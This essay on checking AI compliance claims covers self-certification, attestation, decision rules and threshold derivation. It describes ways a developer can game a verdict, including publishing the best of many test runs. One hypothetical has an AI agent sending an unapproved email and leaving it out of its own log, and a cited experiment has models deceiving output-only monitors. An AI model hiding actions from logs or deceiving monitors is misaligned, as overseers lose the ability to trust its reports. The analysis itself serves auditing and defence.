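# Verifiable thresholds and self-certification in AI compliance documents

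## The parts of a checkable compliance claim

An assurance artifact is a document or signed record stating that an AI system meets some requirement. Examples include system cards (the reports developers publish alongside a model), audit reports, declarations of conformity and bundles of test evidence. The buyers, regulators and members of the public who act on these documents are called "relying parties", and most of them cannot rerun the tests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety, and it lists verifiable audits among the open problems.

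Cryptography can solve some of the problems in checking a compliance claim, but it can't help if the claim's wording makes it impossible to check. This risk is greatest in self-certification, where a party declares that its own system complies. That party may also have chosen the threshold and taken the measurement, in which case nobody else had any part in the verdict.

### An invented example

Suppose a vendor sells a model that reads job applications and draws up a shortlist. In the accompanying document, the vendor calls the model "accurate and fair". To check this claim, an outsider would need to know which system the vendor tested, what it measured and how, what threshold it applied, what rule it used to turn the measurement into a verdict, when it made each of these choices, and who signed the document.

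The vendor may have updated the model since the test, and the buyer may have changed the cut-off score for shortlisting applicants. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "The deployed agent is the one we documented" among six claims that companies commonly make about AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools). Zhao would check this claim by matching the identifiers in the run records, for the model and each control around it, against the versions in force. The cut-off score is one of these controls, and changing it changes every number below.

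As for the measurement, say the vendor ran the model on 1,400 past applications and had recruiters mark which applicants were qualified.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 700 | 700 |
| Qualified | 200 | 300 |
| Qualified and on the shortlist | 160 | 240 |
| Unqualified and on the shortlist | 50 | 40 |
| Shortlisting rate | 30% | 40% |

The model got 1,210 of the 1,400 right, or 86%, but a program that rejected everybody would score 64%, because 900 of the applicants were unqualified. Whether the model is fair depends on the measure. It meets one common criterion, equalized odds, because it shortlists 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group. Another measure, disparate impact, compares the groups' overall shortlisting rates. These are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 0.75, which many people would call unfair. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance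 Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose machine-readable "nutrition labels" for AI systems. Because no definition of fairness is universally correct, they want each label to record which metric the developer chose, any proxies used, and the known limitations. The stranger would also want to know who the recruiters were, since the whole table depends on their marks.

Zhao gives a real case of a score that means little without its method. CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped write, tests how well software spots AI agents whose configuration grants more access than their task needs. One set of five rules gets an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score. Its score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the data source. A rule that flags everything gets 0.601 overall and does slightly better than the five rules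 on two of the six sources.

These numbers don't yet establish whether the model complies. Its ratio of 0.75 fails if the hiring vendor's threshold is 0.8 and passes if it is 0.7. Wasi and colleagues concede that shared metrics would not harmonise legal thresholds, so two regulators could see the same 0.75 on the same label and disagree about whether the model passes. The document also has to give the decision rule: whether the model must meet both fairness criteria or only one, what happens if a record is missing, and how to treat a result so close to the threshold that sampling error could change the outcome.

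Dates matter because a vendor who already knows that the ratio is 0.75 can set the threshold at 0.7, or publish the equalized-odds figures and leave the ratio out. The finished document would look the same as one from a vendor who committed to everything in advance. As a partial remedy, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes computing a digest of the record (a short fingerprint that changes if the record does) and anchoring it outside the organisation. This supports the claim that the record existed by the time of anchoring and has not changed since. The vendor could then anchor its threshold in January and publish a test from March, but an outsider would still have to trust that nobody had run the test before January.

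Zhao puts most of these requirements into a definition. A claim about an AI agent is auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule, all before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Zhao's worked example turns a firm's statement that a person approves every external email into the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy. The new claim is much narrower because it drops emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once, and some narrowing of this sort is probably unavoidable. A checkable version of the hiring vendor's claim would be something like "version 4.1, on these 1,400 applications, shortlisted women at no less than 0.8 times the rate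 of men", which is false on the figures above.

### First, second and third parties

The terms for who does the checking come from ordinary trade in goods. ISO/IEC 17000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary of conformity assessment, sorts assessments by who performs them (ISO, 2020). In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser or a regulator who protects consumers does. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An assessment by a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still first-party.

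In ISO's vocabulary, an attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that the object fulfils the specified requirements. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party one is called a certification. "Self-certification" is therefore nearly a contradiction in terms, and ISO (2004) deprecates the word in ISO/IEC 17050-1, its standard for the supplier's declaration of conformity. The word is still used, even in the blurb for the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17050-1:2010* (2010).

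The supplier's declaration is old and lawful. ISO had a guide to it by 1996, which the 2004 standard replaced. The declaration is meant to give assurance that the product conforms and to make clear who is responsible. A supplier can cite an outside laboratory's results in it but remains fully responsible. A companion ISO standard requires the supplier to keep the supporting documents in a traceable form.

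Regulators accept such declarations for low-risk goods mainly because they are cheap. Business and Maritime West Africa reported that speakers at a World Trade Organization meeting described them as a cost-saving tool that eases market access, and said market surveillance and product liability law can complement them. What counts as low-risk varies. A toaster might need only the maker's declaration in one country but laboratory tests in another, where bad wiring has caused household accidents. The OECD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a study of the European Union, found that imports rose for radio and telecommunications equipment and low-risk medical devices that qualified for a supplier's declaration, but the results for machinery were ambiguous. Exports to the EU from developing countries grew most. These findings don't show whether the goods were as safe.

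The arrangement may not carry over well to the hiring model. An inspector can buy a toaster and test it against a published standard, and the owner of a bad toaster tends to find out. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and no single applicant can observe a ratio of 0.75. The ISO terms don't solve this problem, because ISO defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation and allows it to be general. A vendor could declare conformity with "the model shall be fair" and still be using the terms correctly.

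### Three roles and four grades

A compliance verdict on a system requires three roles: setting the threshold, measuring the system, and judging the measurement against the threshold. The grade of self-certification is the number of these roles that the party being judged holds.

| Grade | Roles the developer holds | The hiring model at this grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | A regulator sets the ratio at 0.8; an independent laboratory runs the test and gives the verdict |
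| 1 | One | The vendor chooses the ratio; the laboratory does the rest |
| 2 | Two | A regulator sets the ratio; the vendor runs the test and declares a pass |
| 3 | All three | The vendor declares its model "accurate and fair" |

A supplier's declaration against a public standard is grade 2. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations to test, and the developer uses statistical tools to check its own system against them. The paper applies this to an automatic braking system and produces a certificate with a defined scope and a trigger for re-certification.

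The count is crude because some roles give a vendor more power than others. If the vendor sets the threshold after seeing the result, an honest laboratory and an honest judge will certify a ratio of 0.75 as fair. So a grade 1 claim can be worse than a grade 2 claim. A vendor who only measures can still choose a flattering pool of applicants. Judging gives the vendor the least influence if the threshold and the rule are written down, because anyone can then repeat the arithmetic. But if the criterion is just "fair", the judge decides nearly everything.

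This is presumably why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating what the company has already selected. It also calls for disclosure of financial ties and for terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. ISO treats these problems separately, defining independence as freedom from another's control and placing freedom from conflicts of interest under impartiality. An auditor who relies on the developer's fees for income could therefore be independent without being impartial.

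Connecticut is trying a fuller split. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the governor signed a bill in June 2026 for a pilot in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems against safety and governance objectives that the state defines. The pilot would be grade 0 if the objectives are precise. But an objective is usually not a threshold, and whoever turns it into a number takes over the first role.

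Self-assessment is much more common in law than independent third-party assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions allow self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some provisions allowing either. The research literature on audits is not much stricter. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor and that over half the documents don't specify an auditor role. About two thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the finding reflects how researchers imagine audits more than how firms carry them out.

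### Where the threshold sits in an attestation system

Network engineers divided the roles more finely when they designed remote attestation, the procedure by which one computer convinces another that it is in a trustworthy state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the reference document, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334. In its terms, an attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which typically come from the manufacturer, under an appraisal policy, a set of rules supplied by the verifier's owner. The verifier then sends a result to the relying party, which applies its own policy.

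For the hiring model, the evidence would be a signed record that version 4.1 scored 0.75, and the reference value would be 0.8. The appraisal policy would be that the score must be at least the reference value. An employer could require 0.9 in its own policy, but only if the result it receives includes the score as well as the word "pass".

The appraisal policy sets the threshold. The number may be supplied as a reference value, but the policy makes it a limit. One check that Birkholz and colleagues list is whether a claim falls within a range bounded by reference values. In one of their examples, a check on how old the evidence is, they write that the appraisal policy decides the threshold. They also speak of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the policy fixes that value.

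So whoever controls the policy controls the verdict. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify policies or reference values compromises the whole process. They also allow one entity to hold any combination of roles, and leave implementers to work out whether the security properties still hold. In a grade 3 self-certification, the vendor legitimately controls the policy. The RFC also advises attention to keeping policies confidential, because they can show attackers where the defences are. That is sensible for firmware, but when a claim is public, outsiders who cannot see the policy learn only that a system passed, not what it had to satisfy.

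The RFC partly solves the dating problem. A verifier can send the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number, to sign together with its evidence, which shows that the attester signed after the nonce was generated. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the evidence may still be much older, so the quiet test run in December remains possible.

Some recent work applies this vocabulary to AI agents. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives each action separate verdicts on whether the policy authorised it and on whether the hardware evidence supports the operator's account of the platform. An action can pass the first check and fail the second. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) separates the policy, which sets out what an organisation must show, from how the organisation runs the tests, and calls for repeatable evidence in place of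 periodic self-attestation. Its framework converts the evidence into success or failure and aggregates the results for the whole organisation. This is convenient for a dashboard, but someone reading only the overall result can't see the 0.75 or the 0.8 unless the underlying records stay available.

### Integrity and truth

Suppose the vendor measures 0.75 but types 0.85 into the record and signs it. The signature is valid, the model version matches, and 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold, so the verifier returns a pass. The record has integrity because nobody has altered it since the vendor made it, but the score in it is false.

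Abak (2026) acknowledges that in *AIREP*, a protocol for signed records of AI decisions, someone with a valid key can correctly sign a false report or leave events out. The protocol's lowest level of assurance shows that a record is well formed and internally consistent, the next that an accepted party wrote it, and the highest that an independent witness has vouched for the latest record in the chain. None establishes that the report is true. The producer also fills in the field that states what each record covers and what it does not.

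Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. Zhao proves this with two hypothetical histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends only emails that a person approved. In the other, it also sends one unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so no sound rule that reads only the log can confirm that every email was approved, even if the log is signed. Disproving the claim is easier because one proven exception is enough. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. It tested a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 when the software running the agent kept the log of its own activity. A log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

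Zhao's remedy is a second writer, a party that records the same events and that the audited party does not control. In the email example, this is the firm's own mail gateway, which another team in the firm runs. ISO would still call that first-party, and Zhao's proofs assume that the other team is honest. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can show which computation produced a number, but not that the applicants included in it were chosen fairly. For the hiring model, the employer is a better second writer, because it has its own list of who applied and who was shortlisted and can calculate the ratio of shortlisting rates without asking the vendor.

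## Comparing a measurement with a threshold

Even if the developer honestly reports the score it measured in the document, and the threshold was public before the test began, these two numbers are not enough to determine whether the system passes. The score is an estimate, so someone has to decide how to account for its error.

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it fails fewer than 50% of specialists' attacks. The developer runs 1,000 attacks and the model fails 490, or 49%. If the promise covers only those 1,000 attacks, the model has passed. But the model will face other attacks in use, and if the promise covers those too, 49% is only an estimate, because a different 1,000 attacks would have given a slightly different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency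 NIST, separates the two cases. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions.

The hiring model's ratio of 0.75 can also be read in two ways. As a measurement of the vendor's 1,400 applications, it is below a threshold of 0.8. As an estimate for future applicants from the same pool, it has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

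### Sampling error

If the test items are independent random draws from the population of interest, the standard error of a failure rate p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.49 and n = 1,000, this is √(0.2499/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 45.9% to 52.1%. That range includes failure rates that break the promise, so the test has not shown that the promise was kept.

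If the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the true failure rate is under 50%, the measured rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below that threshold. That is 2.6 points, so the model must fail 47.4% of the items or fewer. A measured rate of 49% would be enough only if the test had about 6,800 items.

The formula fails if the items are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 results come from 100 attacks run ten times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given attack in the same way. Then the developer has closer to 100 observations than 1,000, and the standard error is about 5 points. The compliance document would still report 49% on 1,000 results, just as it would if the items were independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors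 can be more than three times larger once the analyst accounts for repeated sampling of the same item. A tripled standard error would widen the interval here to 39.7%–58.3%.

AI assurance documents can omit the uncertainty in a measurement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 is judged acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The passage recommends confidence bounds, but the example has none. If the score were a failure rate from 50 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 0.27, above the threshold. With 1,000 trials, it would be about 0.20, still below the threshold.

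### Decision rules and guard bands

Testing laboratories dealt with this problem long before it arose in AI. Their main reference is JCGM 106, a guide by an international committee on measurement, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. It also distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band.

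The guide covers a single measured quantity, such as the mercury in a water sample. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) extends the guide to the proportion of defective units in a process, estimated from a sample. An AI failure rate is a proportion of this kind, so the rule becomes an acceptance number, the largest number of failures a sample can contain and still pass. For a sample of 1,000, that number is 499 without a guard band and 474 with the 2.6-point band.

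*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, compares common decision rules. It gives guard bands in units of U, the expanded uncertainty, which is usually twice the standard error, or about 3.2 points here. The risk in the last column is calculated assuming normally distributed error.

| Rule | Guard band | Score needed when the limit is 50% | Highest risk that a pass is wrong |
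| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple acceptance | None | Under 50% | 50% |
| ISO 14253-1 (2017) | 0.83 U | 47.4% | 5% |
| ILAC's 2009 rule | U | 46.8% | 2.5% |
| Three sigma | 1.5 U | 45.3% | 0.16% |
| Six sigma | 3 U | 40.5% | Under 1 in a million |

A score of 49% passes under simple acceptance and fails under every other rule in the table. ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts, under which 49% would be a "conditional pass", meaning it is within the limit but inside the guard band.

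The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, so that only a clear breach counts as a failure. OIML's guide illustrates this with speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A regulator that needed 95% confidence before acting against the developer would wait for a score above 52.6%. The hiring vendor's 0.75 would pass a threshold of 0.8 under such a rule but fail under a guarded acceptance rule.

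According to ILAC, any laboratory that declares conformity under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, must define its decision rule, agree it with the customer unless the specification already contains one, and identify in its report the rule and the results it covers. ILAC expects this agreement before the measurements, because a result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. The rule must also cover inconclusive results, but the general standards give little help with these. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* expressly gives no rules for acting on them.

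Developers of AI systems have little comparable guidance. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the range of possible values should lie above the acceptance threshold, and find no adopted standard, guideline or case law that clarifies the Act's requirement. They expect the coming standards to deal mostly with procedure and leave such choices to providers.

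A rule must also specify which statistic it applies to. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. They trained each configuration many times, because training results vary by chance, and judged it by its 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the trained copies exceed. One configuration decisively passed a test on its mean score, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. Anyone who deploys a single trained copy might therefore get one that performs badly.

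### Who bears the risk

Measurement specialists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given test, a guard band that lowers one raises the other. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because producer and user agree to accept both kinds of error.

Göb and colleagues argue that two ways of quantifying the consumer's risk complement each other. The first is the probability that a system with a given true failure rate would pass, which is useful for designing the test. Under simple acceptance on 1,000 items, a model that truly fails 52% of the time passes about 10% of the time. The second is the probability that a system is bad given its score, which is what a relying party wants to know. For a measured failure rate of 49%, this probability is about 26% if every failure rate was equally plausible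 beforehand. The result depends on this prior belief about the system. Göb and colleagues want priors to come from past samples or, failing that, from a formal survey of experts. A developer that chose its own prior would have one more way to influence the verdict.

ILAC holds that the recipient of a statement of conformity takes the risk, because the recipient specifies the decision rule. This is reasonable when a factory sends its gauges to a laboratory. The reasoning doesn't apply to self-certification, because the developer picks the rule (often simple acceptance, by default) and the people who rely on the result never agreed to share the risk.

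The rule also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Under simple acceptance, the model with a true failure rate of 52% passes about a third of the time on 100 items, 10% on 1,000, and almost never on 10,000. A developer with a slightly bad model therefore does best with a small test. With the 5% guard band, a developer with a good model does best with a large test. A model with a true failure rate of 48% would fail a 1,000-item test about 65% of the time, because its measured rate must be 47.4% or lower. On 10,000 items the limit rises to 49.2%, and the same model passes about 99% of the time.

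I think the best argument for guard bands in AI compliance is that the party that can afford a better test bears the consequences of a weak one. The argument against them is that good systems fail when testing is expensive. Some legal metrologists use simple acceptance but cap the uncertainty, for instance at a third of the permitted error. For an AI test, this cap would amount to a minimum number of items.

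### The best of ten tests

All of these figures assume that the developer ran one test and published it. They no longer hold if the developer runs several tests and publishes the best result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats to a sound evaluation and gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result.

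Each test of the 52% model has a 10.3% chance of a score under 50%, so the chance that ten independent tests all score 50% or higher is 0.897 to the tenth power, or about 34%. The developer therefore gets at least one passing score about 66% of the time, and the lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 49.6%.

| Tests run | True rate 52%, must score under 50% | True rate 52%, must score 47.4% | True rate 50%, must score 47.4% |
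| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 66% | 1.8% | 40% |

A guard band helps a great deal against the 52% model but much less against a model right at the limit, which has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To reduce that chance to 5%, the required score would have to be about 45.9%, and making this correction requires knowing that there were ten tests.

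Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the developer runs 500 items, then adds items one at a time and stops as soon as the failure rate is under 50%. With no limit on the number of items, the 52% model passes about 36% of the time, even though the developer ran only one test and published all of it.

The 66% figure applies to independent tests. Ten runs on the same 1,000 items would give similar scores, so repetition alone would help the developer less. But a developer can also vary the prompts, the grader or the version of the model, and each variation is another chance to pass.

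Keeping the best of several runs can be fair. For example, a best-of-ten score accurately describes a product that will itself make ten attempts and keep the best. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, distinguishes choosing a piece of work from ranking the systems that produce it. A few attempts are enough to find a good piece of work, provided someone first checks that it complies with the rules, but ranking systems takes tens of runs.

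There is also some evidence against widespread selective reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities once from nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for and once from ten that they had not. Comparing the two estimates gave no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically. However, nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also covers general capability scores, where there is no pass mark and a point either way matters little.

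### What the developer has to disclose

For an outsider to repeat the verdict, then, the document needs the threshold, the decision rule, and at least these facts about the measurement:

- every run of the test on the system, including abandoned runs and earlier versions, since the chance of a lucky pass depends on the number of attempts
- how the developer chose the items, how many distinct items there were, and how often it sampled each one
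- the prompts and settings
- the grader, whether a person or a program, with its instructions and version
- the stopping rule, and when the developer fixed it.

The list of runs is the hardest to check, because an outsider can't see a run that the developer leaves out, even if a cryptographic commitment fixed the threshold in advance.

Published safety claims usually fall well short of this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares what a reader needs for typical claims with what developers usually release. For a claim like "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", the reader needs the prompt set, the judging protocol, the model version and the scoring rubric. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the raters' instructions and the reasons for the threshold. For a claim that outside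 testers found no dangerous capability above a threshold, developers almost never publish the protocol or the rationale. This is a position paper arguing for a conference rule, and its table describes typical practice without counting cases.

One objection to publishing a set of working attacks is that it helps attackers and lets developers train on the prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the concern about misuse. They propose that developers show sensitive material to confidential reviewers, and that a claim no outsider can review should not support a conclusion such as "below threshold".

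### An uncertainty certificate

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, propose a standard record for some of these facts, modelled on the calibration certificate that accompanies a measuring instrument. They want to certify a score that combines three measures on a scale from 0 to 1: how well a model's ranking of cases matches the real outcomes, how much its predictions depend on its declared inputs, and how stable they are when someone disturbs the inputs. The literature calls this statistical composite a compliance score, but a high value doesn't mean that a system complies with any law.

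The certificate is signed, dated and machine-readable. It contains:

- the model, the version of the underlying software, the dataset and the test sample
- the estimate for each component, and the covariance between them (how far their errors move together)
- the combined score and its confidence interval
- the method, including the settings, the random seed and the type of disturbance
- a date by which the issuer must measure again.

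The components covary because they are all computed from the same test sample. An easy sample can raise several of them at once, and then their errors add up instead of cancelling. Sokolov and colleagues estimate this covariance with a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, recompute every component on it, and repeat this 2,000 times. They then use the covariance of the components across these samples to calculate the interval for the combined score. In simulations where they knew the true value, 95% intervals from the paired method contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. Intervals that treated the components as independent contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time.

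In their worked example, two programs check a simulated AI agent. One authorises each action beforehand, and the other checks afterwards whether the action matched the authorisation. The simulation had 1,000 episodes, 492 of them with planted faults, and 300 episodes served as the test set. The two checks scored 0.937 and 0.862, and the product is 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. If the policy threshold is 0.75, the whole interval lies above it and the system allows the action. If the threshold is 0.80, the threshold lies inside the interval and the system escalates the decision instead of allowing or denying the action. Assuming independence would raise the lower end of the interval to 0.773, so with a threshold of 0.77 the system would allow an action that it would escalate under the full calculation.

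The certificate gives the score but not the threshold, so each relying party can apply its own. Both thresholds in the example are illustrative, and justifying a value such as 0.75 is a separate problem. The certificate also doesn't include the number of earlier attempts. A developer could issue itself ten certificates with different test samples and show only the best one, and every entry in it would be correct.

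The choice of method can affect a score more than sampling error does. In a related set of scores on the same simulated data, Sokolov and colleagues disturbed the inputs by adding random noise instead of swapping extreme values. Every combined score rose, by between 1.1 and 3.4 times the width of its confidence interval. The certificate shows which type of disturbance the developer chose, but the interval doesn't cover the difference between types.

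### Whether the test measures the right thing

A larger sample narrows the interval around what the test measures, which may not be the property in the claim. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such a case. In the original SWE-bench, a model had to fix a reported problem in a program and passed only if its change satisfied a set of automated tests. Some tests were so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and some task descriptions allowed several readings while the tests covered only one. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark could understate models' abilities. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems to produce a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, which it has since stopped using too.

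A test that understates a model's capability helps the developer meet a safety policy that requires the capability to stay below a threshold, whereas the same error only reduces the developer's prestige when the aim is a high score. Running more test items just makes the wrong result look more certain.

In safety tests, researchers often measure a model's defences by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and others, who found that comparisons of these rates between systems often rest on measurements that don't match or have low validity. They also cite an experiment in which models gave deceptive answers to harmful requests and fooled every monitor that judged the output alone. A grader that judged only the output would miscount the failures in every sample, and the standard error would not reveal the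 mistake.

Test conditions can also differ from real use. Platte and colleagues compared the usual test, on a random share of the data from the same recording sessions, with tests on phones or people absent from the training data. The usual test overstated the score by 0.14 for new phones and 0.41 for new people. Sampling error can't explain gaps this large, and finding them required collecting data from the new phones and people.

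## Deriving thresholds that outsiders can recompute

An outsider with a full account of the test can reproduce the verdict and still not know why the limit is 50% rather than 40%. To check the threshold, the outsider also needs the formula and inputs used to derive it, and the evidence for each input.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. This test is useful, but an arbitrary threshold can pass it, because evaluators might agree that a model had crossed a limit without knowing why the limit was set there.

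A risk threshold defines how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. A capability threshold defines what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set and justify capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. The most detailed attempt to do this with published numbers is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), which tries to derive minimum thresholds that every developer could share.

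### Expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start by dividing the danger into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware. For each pathway they multiply three quantities:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The difference, summed over all pathways, is the harm the model adds. They then multiply that harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface and below 1 if the developer restricts access. It is above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

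If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its success probability is the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach, long used by nuclear engineers, to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It warns that the approach assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail, which is hard to do for general-purpose AI.

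In an invented case with one pathway, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, for a total of $100 million. A new model would raise the number of attempts to 12,000. A regulator will accept at most $50 million of added harm a year, which caps the total at $150 million. If all 12,000 attempts succeeded, the harm would be $1.2 billion, so the highest acceptable success rate under public release is $150 million divided by $1.2 billion, or 12.5%. The capability threshold would be the test score that corresponds to that rate.

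Changing only the release multiplier moves the threshold a long way:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Highest acceptable success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | 2 | 10.4% |
| Public access | 1 | 12.5% |
| Vetted customers, loose checks | 0.2 | 29% |
| Vetted customers, strict checks | 0.1 | 50% |

A developer that persuades the regulator its customer checks deserve 0.1 instead of 0.2 can release a much more dangerous model. The other inputs matter too. If the model attracted 15,000 attempts instead of 12,000, the threshold under public access would fall to 10%, the criminals' success rate without AI, because the extra attempts alone would use up the whole allowance.

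The result also depends on what "without AI" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers measure added risk against different baselines, some of which shift over time, so the total can rise without anyone noticing. In the invented case, suppose each new model is compared with the previous one and adds $40 million in harm. Every release is within the $50 million limit, but five releases add $200 million.

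### Three results

**Cyberattacks.** Anterola and colleagues begin with a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They split this among ten pathways and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would increase attempts and success rates. For one kind of phishing, they multiply 80 million attempts a year by a 20% increase in attempts, a 12% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $19.2 billion in added harm. Across all ten pathways, they estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

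Anyone with a spreadsheet can reproduce that figure from the published tables. But another team starting from the same evidence would probably get a different one, because the pathway figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion. The paper also gives two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies, 60% from a test and 8.4% from multiplying the stages together. It uses the 60%. With 8.4%, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

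The dollar figure still supports a coarse conclusion. The paper compares it with the $1 billion in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. The estimated cybercrime harm from public access exceeds that amount across its whole range, and would do so even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the added harm from the more common kinds of attack. The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the paper's is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds.

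Conclusions about restricted access are much weaker. The paper estimates that access for vetted customers adds $0.32 billion in harm, which is under the reference. But that estimate depends on multipliers the paper calls "uncited author priors", and multipliers a little over three times as large would push the harm above the reference. The paper also calculates that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to bring the harm down to $1 billion. That target runs from about 0.7% to 7% over the full range of the cybercrime estimate.

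The proposed cyber threshold is a test result and doesn't use any of these dollar figures. A model needs stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had done so. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They calculate that a model that never completes the simulation still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm under public access, so a threshold based on the $1 billion reference would be far lower.

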